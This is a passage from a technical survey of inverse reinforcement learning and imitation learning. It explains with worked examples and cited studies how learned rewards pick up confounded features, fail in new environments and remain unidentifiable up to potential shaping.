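A habit is different because the expert has an alternative and usually doesn't use it. Suppose the courier can reach the goal over the blue tile, (1, 1), or by an equally good route that avoids it, (1, 0). The courier still cares only about the goal and reaches it 90 per cent of the time, but out of habit takes the blue route on four of every five successful trips. The blue route accounts for 72 per cent of all trips, the plain route for 18 per cent and route B for 10 per cent.

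These frequencies determine both weights. The courier reaches the goal by the plain route 1.8 times as often as they take B, so w_1 = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.588. They take the blue route four times as often as the plain one, so w_2 = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The habit has more than twice the weight of the goal. If the learner later has to choose between the plain route to the goal and the three blue tiles that don't reach the goal, it chooses the tiles 97 per cent of the time.

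More recordings of this courier make the estimate more precise but not more accurate. With a million trips, the learner would be almost certain that a blue tile is worth 1.386. In the original delivery example, the learner had no data that could separate the features. Here it has that data, but it treats every regularity in the courier's behaviour as a preference because the maximum entropy formula allows no other explanation.

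In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the spoon's approach from the front of the patient's face resembles a habit. The researchers generated trajectories by adding random actions to one trained expert policy, so most kept its direction of approach. They trained the reward on 52,326 comparisons, and it ranked 97.6 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly even though it gave higher values to a spoon behind the patient's head. The held-out trajectories came from the same source as the training data, so they could not reveal the mistake.

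In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) note that people who push a robot arm to change one feature often change others by accident. If these accidents go in different directions, they should average out over many corrections. But if a person always lifts the arm slightly while pushing it sideways, the learner will give height some weight. Recordings of other people would help in that case, unless they all push the same way.

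### Valued features missing from the list

When the expert values something that the learner cannot represent, it still affects the demonstrations. The learner can then give the weight to any listed feature that varies with it, as happened with the blue tile when "goal" was missing. Tien and colleagues tested this in the feeding task by hiding the food from the reward model. The robot's success rate was 97.3 per cent when the model received all the relevant information and 4.0 per cent when the food was hidden. In the hidden-food case, the robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

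The learned reward put more weight on one part of the distance between spoon and mouth, which affects the true reward, and on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action, which do not. A robot trained on the true reward, with the same restricted view, succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time. The robot therefore did not need information about the food to feed the patient once it had the true reward, but the reward model needed that information to learn the true reward.

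Bobu and colleagues show how an unvalued feature's weight changes during a single correction. Their robot carries a mug and updates its weights using the difference between the features of the corrected path and those of the planned one. Maximum entropy IRL makes a similar update using average features. In one test, the robot's reward model included only the mug's distance from the table. A person pushed the arm to keep the mug upright. The pushes also changed the arm's height, so the robot adjusted its weight on distance from the table, and its path began to oscillate.

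Their remedy is to have the robot estimate how well any set of weights could explain what the person did. If none explains it well, the robot changes its weights very little. The researchers tested this on a simulated demonstration meant to keep a cup away from a person's body, when the robot's features covered only efficiency, the table and the laptop. The robot's belief stayed spread almost evenly over all the weights, with low confidence in each.

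This works when no listed feature is a good substitute for the missing one. In the delivery example, blue tiles explain the courier's choices exactly, so the robot would be confident in the wrong explanation. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain a person's input fairly well with the features it has and mistake the missing feature's effect for slight noise. They expect that much more, and more varied, input would eventually include something that none of the robot's hypotheses could explain. That would show that a feature was missing, but someone would still have to add it.

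A missing feature can also undo the guarantee that a learner who matches the expert's features will match its reward. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, consider a row of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The expert goes right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells. The learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell. If every starting cell is equally likely, a policy that goes left and moves between the first two cells spends just as much time in the middle. This policy matches the expert on everything the learner can see, but it loses as much reward as the expert gains.

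Haug and colleagues measure this danger with a quantity they call the teaching risk, ρ. If the learner sees some of the features and not others, ρ is the length of the part of the true weight vector that falls on the unseen ones, after scaling the whole vector to length 1. When the learner matches the expert on the features it can see,

|difference in true value| ≤ ρ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖

where μ_E and μ(π) include the unseen features. In the delivery example, leaving out the goal gives ρ = 1, its largest possible value. Leaving out the blue tile gives ρ = 0, so the learner loses nothing. A designer who knew which features were unvalued could therefore delete them safely.

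The teaching risk depends only on the true weights and on what the learner can see, so more demonstrations do not lower it. Better demonstrations may not help either. In the five-cell example, Haug and colleagues show that the expert can improve the worst possible outcome by demonstrating a suboptimal policy, moving between the middle cell and the one to its right. The learner may still copy the mirror image of this policy, but that does less harm than copying the mirror image of the optimal one.

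### Experts with different tastes

Pooling demonstrations from several people can give reward weight to a feature that only some of them value. Each person's taste affects which states appear in their demonstrations, and the learner treats all those states as examples of doing the task well. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* uses a causal diagram to describe the resulting correlation between the states that particular experts prefer and the label "expert".

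Suppose two couriers both want to reach the goal and do so equally often. One also likes blue tiles and takes the blue route on four of every five successful trips, while the other is indifferent to them and takes it on half. If each supplies the same number of recordings, 65 per cent of the pooled successful trips take the blue route. The learner therefore gives blue a weight of ln(65/35) ≈ 0.619, although the correct weight is 1.386 for the first courier and zero for the second. An employer who only wants parcels to arrive would also give it zero.

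The learned weight on blue depends on each courier's share of the recordings. If the first courier made nine tenths of them, the weight would rise to about 1.208, even though neither courier had changed their behaviour. Adding recordings in the same proportions would only make the estimate for that mixture more precise. Recordings from more couriers would bring the weight closer to zero if those who avoid blue tiles balanced those who like them, but not if most couriers shared the first one's taste.

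## When a wrong weight leads to bad behaviour

Giving reward weight to an unvalued feature often does no harm. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations earns as much reward as the expert in the environment where the demonstrations took place. In the delivery example, the learner that splits the reward equally between the goal and the blue tile delivers the parcel on 90 per cent of trips, as the courier does.

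The true weights are (2.197, 0) and the learned weights are (1.099, 1.099), so the learner undervalues the goal by about 1.099 and overvalues a blue tile by the same amount. Route A has one more of each than route B, so the two errors cancel and the learner correctly compares the routes, which was the only choice the courier faced.

This defence of feature matching holds only if the environment stays the same, the feature list includes everything the expert values, and the learner can match the expert.

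### A new environment

Suppose a planner takes the learned weights ŵ to a new environment and finds the best policy for them, with feature expectations μ̂. The best policy for the true weights w has feature expectations μ*. The planner chose μ̂, so ŵ·μ̂ is at least as large as ŵ·μ*. Rearranging gives a limit on the true reward lost:

w·μ* − w·μ̂ ≤ (ŵ − w)·(μ̂ − μ*)

The right-hand side multiplies the error in each weight by how much the two policies differ in that feature. An error in a weight is therefore harmless if the planner cannot change the feature in the new environment. It can cause a large loss if the planner can collect far more of an overvalued feature than the best policy would. When the courier's learner chooses three blue tiles over a delivery, the right-hand side is 1.099 + 3 × 1.099, or about 4.39. The actual loss is 2.197, the whole value of a delivery.

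The danger comes from options that the expert never had a chance to refuse. The original environment is safer because the demonstrations also show what the expert turned down. If the route with three blue tiles had been open to the courier from the start, a courier who cares only about the goal would have taken it as rarely as route B, perhaps on 5 per cent of trips each. The only weights that fit those frequencies are (2.89, 0), so blue gets no weight.

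Even then, a wrong reward may work in a new environment. Michaud and colleagues took the grid-world reward that depended on whether a goal block was visible and tested it in a version with two goal blocks. The learned reward for reaching a block fell to about 0, but reaching one was still the agent's best option because the reward was slightly negative everywhere else. A policy trained on the learned reward therefore had almost the same true return as one trained on the true reward. The researchers point out that if the environment had contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, an agent trained on the learned reward would have gone straight to that object and earned no true reward.

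### A missing valued feature

Leaving out a valued feature can do harm even when the environment stays the same, as Haug and colleagues showed with a row of five cells. The same could happen to the courier's learner if there were a third route, D, which crosses one blue tile and misses the goal. Say the courier takes A on 90 per cent of trips and B and D on 5 per cent each. A learner whose only feature is the number of blue tiles can't tell A from D. To match the courier's average of 0.95 blue tiles, maximum entropy IRL takes A and D on 47.5 per cent of trips each. It matches the average exactly but delivers fewer than half of the parcels. A matching method with no preference for high entropy could take D on 95 per cent of trips and deliver nothing.

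Tien and colleagues also measured how far the learned reward was from the true one in the feeding task, using EPIC, a distance between reward functions designed to ignore differences that don't affect the best policy. On the kind of trajectories used to train the reward, the distance was 0.68 with the food hidden and 0.17 with full information. Checking the learned reward against the true one would therefore have exposed the problem before the robot learned a policy, but this is possible only in a benchmark, where someone has already written down the true reward.

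### An expert the learner cannot match

Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner's reinforcement learning algorithm can do as well as the expert on any weighting of the features. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives an example on Arbital where this assumption is false. An expert playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot learn to do, so collecting a star reliably distinguishes the expert from the learner. A learner rewarded for stars may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the expert.

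A small example shows the mechanism, though Christiano gives no numbers. The expert cares only about the score. The learner has two policies, one that plays for points and one that chases stars and occasionally gets one.

| | Score | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Learner playing for points | 0.8 | 0 |
| Learner chasing stars | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mixture closest to the expert | 0.70 | 0.02 |

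Suppose the learner starts with the policy that plays for points, which is already as good as the expert. Subtracting its features from the expert's gives weights of (0, 0.6), so the first learned reward counts only stars. A policy trained on that reward chases stars and scores 0.2.

The algorithm then looks for the mixture of the two policies that lies closest to the expert. If it chases stars a fraction p of the time, the squared distance is

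(0.6p)² + (0.6 − 0.1p)²

The learner's distance from the expert is smallest when p = 0.06/0.37, or about 16 per cent. The learner loses about 0.10 of its score to reduce that distance from 0.600 to 0.592. Following the maximum entropy gradient with the same two options also gives 16 per cent, but both weights keep growing because the features never match.

The learner loses more when the unvalued behaviour is more conspicuous. If the expert's star total were 1 instead of 0.6, the learner would chase stars 27 per cent of the time and its score would fall to 0.64.

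Christiano proposes that the expert inspect the learned rule and change the demonstration. If a player finds that the program recognises them as human by the stars they collect, they stop collecting stars and play again for points. In the example, the new demonstration has features (0.8, 0), which the learner can match exactly. If the program then recognises the player by another difference, they repeat the process. The player may be able to read the rule from the weights if the reward is linear. If it is more complicated, they could experiment in the game to see what makes the program classify them as human.

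Christiano expects this to be much harder in general. Humans and AI systems may take different kinds of paths through a game, and a person may be unable to play like the machine. He suggests that the person could control an AI player through instructions such as "move to point X". Alternatively, he suggests that an optimiser could search for a trajectory that is close to the person's but that the classifier misclassifies as the machine's.

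The remedy also addresses only features that the learner fails to match. The courier's learner crosses exactly as many blue tiles as the courier, so an expert comparing their counts would find nothing to change. The weight on blue would still make the learner behave badly in a new street.

### Inspecting the learned reward

An expert could instead look for suspicious weights directly. Michaud and colleagues argue that this may be easier than inspecting a policy, because a goal such as getting to the airport is often simpler than the route there. When they inspected a reward learned for the Atari game Seaquest, they correctly found that it relied on the score display.

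A policy trained on the learned reward still earned 540 points without the display, compared with 712 with it. A policy trained on the true reward fell further, from 1,746 to 934, so at least part of the drop was not caused by the learned reward. The inspection showed what the learned reward depended on, but not how much removing the display would lower a policy's score.

Michaud and colleagues explain that the usual inspection methods treat every change in a network's output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by a large positive number greatly changes the outputs but doesn't change the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may hardly change the outputs, yet it can send the agent to the wrong place. They warn that these methods can miss problems and so give "a false sense of security". Their evidence comes from networks trained to predict the true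 reward on an expert's play, and rewards inferred from behaviour alone are likely to be less accurate.

### Accurate rewards and failed robots

The most detailed evidence on when a wrong weight does harm comes from a 2022 study by Tien and colleagues. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded it with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones, which produced both good and bad trajectories. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in every pair and trained a neural network on these labels. They then trained a second policy on the reward the network had learned.

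The largest dataset for each task had 52,326 comparisons. The table shows how often the learned reward ranked held-out comparisons correctly and how often policies trained on each reward succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
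| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failed policy a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the failed policy scored 45.0 and the other scored 3.4. The failures therefore came from the learned rewards, not from reinforcement learning failing to optimise them.

More data helped only in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7 per cent with 780 comparisons to 60.3 per cent with the largest dataset. In the hidden-food comparison, a reward learned with full information reached 97.3 per cent on the same task, so success also varies with the training setup.

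The Reacher failure shows how a small wrong weight can determine what a policy does. In the training data, the arm happened to move slightly faster in states with high reward, so the learned reward put a slight positive weight on its angular velocity. This made little difference among the recorded trajectories. But the arm can spin far faster than it did in any recording, and the policy made it do so instead of reaching for the target. In the inequality above, this corresponds to a small error in the weight and a very large change in the feature.

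The Itch Scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch because the learned reward overvalued the movement of two joints. In each task, the policy moved into states where the training data gave little guidance, so high accuracy on held-out data did little to prevent bad behaviour. A larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training distribution (EPIC distance 0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the states the policies visited (0.71 against 0.60).

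Noisy labels widened the gap between accuracy and behaviour. Some rewards with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse policies than rewards that were trained on less data and had 98.5 per cent accuracy.

Tien and colleagues then removed the distractor features, which are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, these included the joint angles and angular velocities. The policy's performance improved almost linearly as they removed more of these features, and was much better once all were gone. Test accuracy also rose slightly, so the data must have contained some evidence against these features that the network had not used.

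Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the main mistake involved the signed difference between spoon and mouth. The true reward also uses this difference, but as a distance, and deleting unvalued features can't correct the form of a valued one. In Itch Scratching, the robot still failed after the researchers removed the distractors, added more data and enlarged the network. It improved greatly only when they added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had made a scratching movement.

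Two other fixes failed. Penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution gave it a second imperfect score to exploit, and performance got worse. Success rates were also still poor after 50 rounds of collecting new comparisons from the policy's own behaviour.

These results show that the problem can be severe, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose tasks that exhibited it. In another task, HalfCheetah, which uses a simulated running robot, the reward learned from the largest dataset correctly favoured the policy trained on the true reward. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

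### Evidence from demonstrations

Tien and colleagues learned rewards from preferences between trajectories. There is less direct evidence from demonstrations, and much of it concerns adversarial imitation. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained robots to handle objects by imitating human operators, using images as input. They found that the discriminator tended to associate irrelevant visual details with the expert, so its reward carried little information about the task and the policy performed poorly. When they constrained the discriminator to prevent this, their method clearly outperformed both standard adversarial imitation and behavioural cloning.

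This failure is somewhat different from the spinning arm. If the discriminator can recognise the expert by the background, nothing the robot does with its arm will change the discriminator's output, so the reward can't guide the robot's behaviour. A wrong-proxy policy can arise only if the robot can control an irrelevant feature. Neither study measures how often maximum entropy IRL produces such a policy when given demonstrations and a feature list that includes confounded features.

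### The brake light

Behavioural cloning also provides evidence from demonstrations, although it learns no reward. In the best-known example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded actions well. But on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A second network, trained on images without the dashboard, has to use the pedestrian as its cue and drives well.

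The same confusion in a learned reward could make an agent brake too much, whereas the clone brakes too little. If the reward favours braking with the light on, the agent can collect it at any time by braking, because braking turns on the light.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one network its previous action as an extra input, either as a number in the state description or as a symbol on the screen, and compared it with a network that lacked this input. Both predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but the network with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better than the other network but played worse.

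They also cited another team's driving experiment in a realistic video game. Adding the car's past positions improved predictions of the expert's actions, but the car drove about half as far (145 compared with 269 on the study's distance measure), and its average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5.

Their fix starts by training one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every possible set of causes. The learner then finds the right set either by asking the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree most, or by trying the policies to see which earn the most reward. In the two control tasks, trying the policies identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes. It also restored most of the lost performance in the Atari games, where asking the expert did not help.

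One drawback of trials for IRL is that they require the total true reward of each run. A learner with this information would have much less need to infer a reward from demonstrations. The method also needs inputs that separate causes from irrelevant features, and the results got worse when the researchers mixed the inputs of one task together. They tested the fix only in simple settings with a confounded input that they had added themselves.

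In one of these tests, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, adversarial imitation overcame the extra input, though it took about 1,500 episodes. This makes sense if the learner is matching behaviour, because a policy that repeats its last action soon behaves differently from the expert, and the discriminator can detect the difference. But on the Atari games, adversarial imitation never did better than chance.

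### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that many cases of causal confusion arise because the clone copies the expert's previous action. Consider a driver who waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green. A rule that always repeats the last action predicts every action in the recording correctly except one, but a car that follows this rule never leaves the light.

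They proposed that this happens when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can recover past actions from its observations. To test this, they removed velocities from the observations of six simulated robots and gave the clones two successive observations at a time. In every task, a clone's next action was easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's was. For Hopper, the prediction error for the clone was about one eighth of the error for the expert. Clones that repeated their past actions more also tended to get less reward.

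In five of the six tasks, clones given two observations still did better than clones given one, because a single observation does not show how fast anything is moving. So rather than remove the history, Wen and colleagues trained the network to discard information about the previous action unless it also helped predict the next one. This raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 in a two-legged walking task, although the experts reached 1,780 and 2,428. The method required knowing in advance which feature was misleading, and it brought little improvement when the robots learned from images.

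### Confounding or covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, disputed the causal explanation. A confounder, in the strict statistical sense, makes the observed relation between two variables differ from the one an experiment would find. Spencer and colleagues argued that de Haan and colleagues' tests had none, because the learner could observe all the relevant variables. With unlimited data covering every situation, ordinary cloning would recover the expert's policy.

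They attribute the problem to covariate shift driven by feedback. If a car brakes by mistake, its previous action at the next step is "braking". This makes it more likely to brake again, so one small error leads to a long series of errors.

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes:

- If the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, collecting enough data solves the problem.
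- If it can't, but the expert sometimes visits every state that the learner will reach, the learner can use a simulator to find out where it goes and correct for the shift. Its total loss then grows in proportion to the number of steps T, instead of T².
- If the expert never visits some of those states, the learner has to ask the expert for help.

Spencer and colleagues found that the usual benchmarks belong to the easiest regime and that plain cloning did very well on them. This weakens the case for special causal methods on those benchmarks, but the problem remains for reward learning. The courier's demonstrations leave out the situations that matter, and more of the same trips would not add them under either explanation. Spencer and colleagues also accept that a cause hidden from the learner would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data.

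Recent work has not settled the argument. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, mention both explanations and call the family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They also prove that one case doesn't go away with more data. In that case, a small network learns to correct a large robot model from a human operator who takes over when the robot makes a mistake. The network's training target is the operator's action minus the large model's action.

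If the small network receives the large model's action as an input, it can reproduce the second part of the target by copying that input with the sign reversed. It must then learn the operator's whole action from a few corrections, as it would when cloning the operator from scratch. Guo and colleagues solved this by not giving the small network the large model's action. On a real socket-insertion task, two hours of human data raised the success rate from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent.

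Robot models trained on many tasks have similar weaknesses. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), their training data can associate a task with a particular scene, camera position or movement, and a model may then act on its visual input instead of its instructions. More data helps only if it includes the relevant variation. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes how a policy can also come to depend on a background texture because the texture is easier to learn than an object's shape and position, even when shape and position better predict the right action.

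### Proxy goals under a correct reward

A policy can pursue the wrong goal even when its reward is right. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The reward was always for reaching the cheese, but in most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the corner instead. Langosco and colleagues had shown in 2022 that agents make this kind of mistake when training contains no cases that separate the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested what happens when such cases are rare.

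Suppose the total reward in any maze is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, and training stops once the policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible, the result can be a mouse that ignores the cheese.

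In the experiments, standard training produced this mistake until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the mazes. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1 per cent when the cheese usually lay on a dish and the mouse could mistake the dish for the goal.

The researchers also tried choosing training mazes by regret, the difference between the best possible reward and what the agent actually earns. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere in only 1 per cent of the original mazes, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods they tested learned the right goal. The approach was less reliable when the program had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own runs. In the game with keys and chests, one method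 that did this performed worse than standard training.

This remedy depends on having the correct reward in the rare mazes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. A reward learned from demonstrations is least reliable in those mazes. If the expert only ever found cheese in the corner, the learned reward may favour the corner, and training on more unusual mazes would reinforce the mistake.

A policy that pursues the wrong proxy therefore doesn't prove that the learned reward is wrong. Tien and colleagues could blame the reward because the failed policy earned more of it than a successful one did. In mazes with the cheese away from the corner, a cheese-seeking mouse would earn more of the correct reward than the corner-seeking one, so the fault lies in how the policy was trained.

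Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which proxy an agent is likely to adopt. They rewarded agents for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then let them choose between pairs of other objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more popular one in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, although the reward gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

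Some agents then trained a second time with a different object as the goal. They still favoured features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents favoured it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. The experiments used one type of network and one training run per agent, so other systems may behave differently. But if the effect is general, continuing to train a policy with a better reward may not remove the goal it first learned from a faulty learned reward.

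## What demonstrations can and cannot identify

The courier's learner fails on new streets because several rewards fit the demonstrations and it picked a wrong one. How many rewards fit depends on how the expert chooses actions. An expert who always takes the best action shows only which action is best, but if the expert sometimes makes mistakes, how often they make each one also shows how much worse that action is. Theorists have described the full set of rewards that fit the demonstrations in both cases.

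### Experts who always take the best action

Ng and Russell gave the first such description in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^-1 R ≥ 0

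Here R is a list of rewards, one per state. Each row of the matrix P_π gives the probabilities of the next state when the expert acts as usual in one state, and the same row of P_a gives them when the expert takes action a instead. I is the identity matrix. Expanding the inverse shows what the second part of the formula measures:

(I − γP_π)^-1 R = R + γP_π R + γ²P_π² R + …

This adds the current reward to the average discounted reward at each later step, which gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. Multiplying by P_π − P_a subtracts the average value of the next state after action a from its average value after the expert's action. The condition holds when deviating from the policy once, in any state, would not increase the expert's average total discounted reward.

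Suppose a courier who never makes mistakes always takes route A, which reaches the goal and crosses one blue tile, and never route B, which does neither. If each route ends in its own final state, the condition reduces to R(A) ≥ R(B), or w_1 + w_2 ≥ 0. Half of all possible weight pairs satisfy this condition. For example, a courier with weights (−1, 2) dislikes reaching the goal but likes blue tiles enough to take route A anyway.

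The rewards that pass make up the *feasible reward set*. Each inequality is linear in R, so if the rewards have upper and lower limits, the set is a polytope (a shape with flat faces). The set is larger when the learner has only recordings, which show the expert's actions only in the states the expert visited. A reward then passes if at least one policy that agrees with the recorded actions is optimal under it.

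The zero reward always satisfies the optimality conditions, because it gives every state a value of zero and every comparison becomes 0 ≥ 0. Amin and Singh point out that no number of experiments can rule it out, since an expert who wants nothing may behave in any way, including exactly like an expert who wants something. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifferent experts would therefore misjudge some experts who are not indifferent. They accept any answer from the algorithm when the expert is indifferent, and require the right one otherwise.

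If the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, a second reward always fits the demonstrations. It gives 1 for whatever the expert does in each state and 0 for anything else. This reward treats every habit as a goal, and a planner that maximises it copies the expert.

### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh distinguish *representational* ambiguity, which can never affect behaviour, from ambiguity that another environment could remove. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes only the units. Adding a constant c to every state's reward raises every state's value by c/(1 − γ), which cancels when the condition compares two actions. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states are therefore equivalent. The constant does not affect behaviour here because the agent in this theorem acts forever. In a task that can end early, a bonus for every step would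 give the agent a reason to delay finishing.

The second kind, which they call *experimental*, arises when two rewards explain the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. To tell the two kinds apart, they rescale each reward to run from 0 to 1. Two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment with those states exactly when their rescaled versions are equal.

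The ambiguity between the goal and the blue tile is experimental. A courier who values only the goal gives rewards of (1, 0, 1, 0) to the end states of four routes: A, B, the plain route to the goal, and the route with three blue tiles that misses it. A courier who values only blue tiles gives them (1, 0, 0, 3), or (1/3, 0, 0, 1) after rescaling. The two sets of rewards differ even after rescaling, so some choice of routes would separate the couriers, although A and B cannot. The same is true of any feature confounded with a valued one, unless the two go together in every possible environment, in which case the mistake would never matter.

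### Experts who choose noisily

The frequencies of a noisy expert's choices carry more information, but they still do not determine the reward. In maximum causal entropy IRL, the probability of an action is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

where V(s) is the value of state s, including a bonus for randomness, and Q(s,a) is the reward for taking action a plus the discounted average value of the next state. Rearranging gives

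r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. The learner can estimate the first term by counting the expert's actions, but nothing in the behaviour reveals V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function of the state. Each choice gives a different reward, and all of these rewards predict the expert's action frequencies exactly. With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 500 unknown numbers. The frequencies in each state add up to 1, so they supply 400 independent values and leave 100 numbers free, one per state.

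Any two of these rewards differ by *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The amount subtracted when the expert leaves a state cancels the amount added when it entered, once both are discounted.

For example, a courier at a depot can turn left onto a bridge or right onto a road, and either way reaches the customer's door on the second step. The true reward is 1 for that second step, and γ is 0.9. If the bridge has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0, shaping adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for the left turn and subtracts 5 from the reward for the step off the bridge.

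| Reward | Left, over the bridge | Right, along the road | Left, once it leads to a dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Shaped | 4.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 5) = 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

While the bridge is open, the two routes are equally good under both rewards. If the bridge closes and the left turn leads to a dead end, a planner using the shaped reward still gets the early reward for turning left but never incurs the later deduction that would cancel it, so it turns left and delivers nothing.

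This would not happen if the learner attached the advance to the move from depot to bridge instead of to the left turn. But then the demonstrations would place no limit on the reward for moving from the depot to the dead end, because nobody made that move. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) conclude that none of the standard models of an expert can guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

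The courier's blue tile is also a case of shaping. Without discounting, a potential of 2.197 on the tile moves the courier's reward from the goal back to the tile and leaves route A's total unchanged. Describing the reward by features causes the harm, because a learner that rewards one blue tile then rewards all of them.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a version of these results for continuous states and actions, such as the positions and movements of a robot arm. Demonstrations again identify the reward only up to shaping, and they do not constrain its value in situations that the expert has no chance of reaching.

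Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Kang stresses that the ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is". Economists usually remove it by assuming that one action in each state has a reward of zero. If that assumption is wrong, the learner still fits the data perfectly, but with another of the shaped rewards.

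Kang also explains why adversarial IRL has the same ambiguity, even though it tries to learn the reward and the potential separately. Even if training succeeds completely, the discriminator learns only log π(a|s), which contains the same information as the expert's action frequencies. This identifies the reward only when four further conditions hold: the reward depends on the state alone, the transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches the exact equilibrium.

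### The condition for features

Most learners use a short list of features, which leaves far fewer rewards to choose from. For a task of fixed length with deterministic transitions and no discounting, a short calculation shows which weights remain ambiguous. At each step, the formula for a noisy expert gives

log π(a_t|s_t) = w·φ(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Adding up the steps of a trajectory τ cancels every V except the one for the starting state, so

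log P(τ) = w·φ(τ) − V(start)

where φ(τ) is the trajectory's total of each feature. For a second trajectory τ′ from the same start, subtraction removes the last V as well:

log P(τ) − log P(τ′) = w·(φ(τ) − φ(τ′))

Another weight vector w′ predicts the same behaviour exactly when it gives the same answer for every such pair, which means

(w − w′)·(φ(τ) − φ(τ′)) = 0

Demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish two weight vectors whose difference is orthogonal to every feature difference between available trajectories with the same start. In the delivery example, the only feature difference is (1, 1), for route A minus route B. This is orthogonal to (1, −1), so adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the weights leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, the weights (2.197, 0), (0, 2.197) and (−2.803, 5) all give the same predictions.

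The trajectories must have the same start because the expert doesn't choose where to begin. If the courier hates rain but has to work in all weather, "raining" has the same total on every route they could take that day, so any weight on it fits the demonstrations equally well, however strongly the courier feels about rain.

Some free directions are harmless, such as raising all five position weights equally in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator. Others matter once the environment changes, as when a new street is added in the delivery example. Orthogonality in one environment does not show whether a free direction is harmless or would matter in another environment.

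When transitions involve chance, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a direction is free if, under the expert's policy, no action the expert might take changes the expected future total of that combination of features. They also prove that the free directions do not depend on the expert's true weights. A designer who knows the environment and the feature list could therefore find them before recording any demonstrations.

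### Errors about what the expert could do, knew and planned

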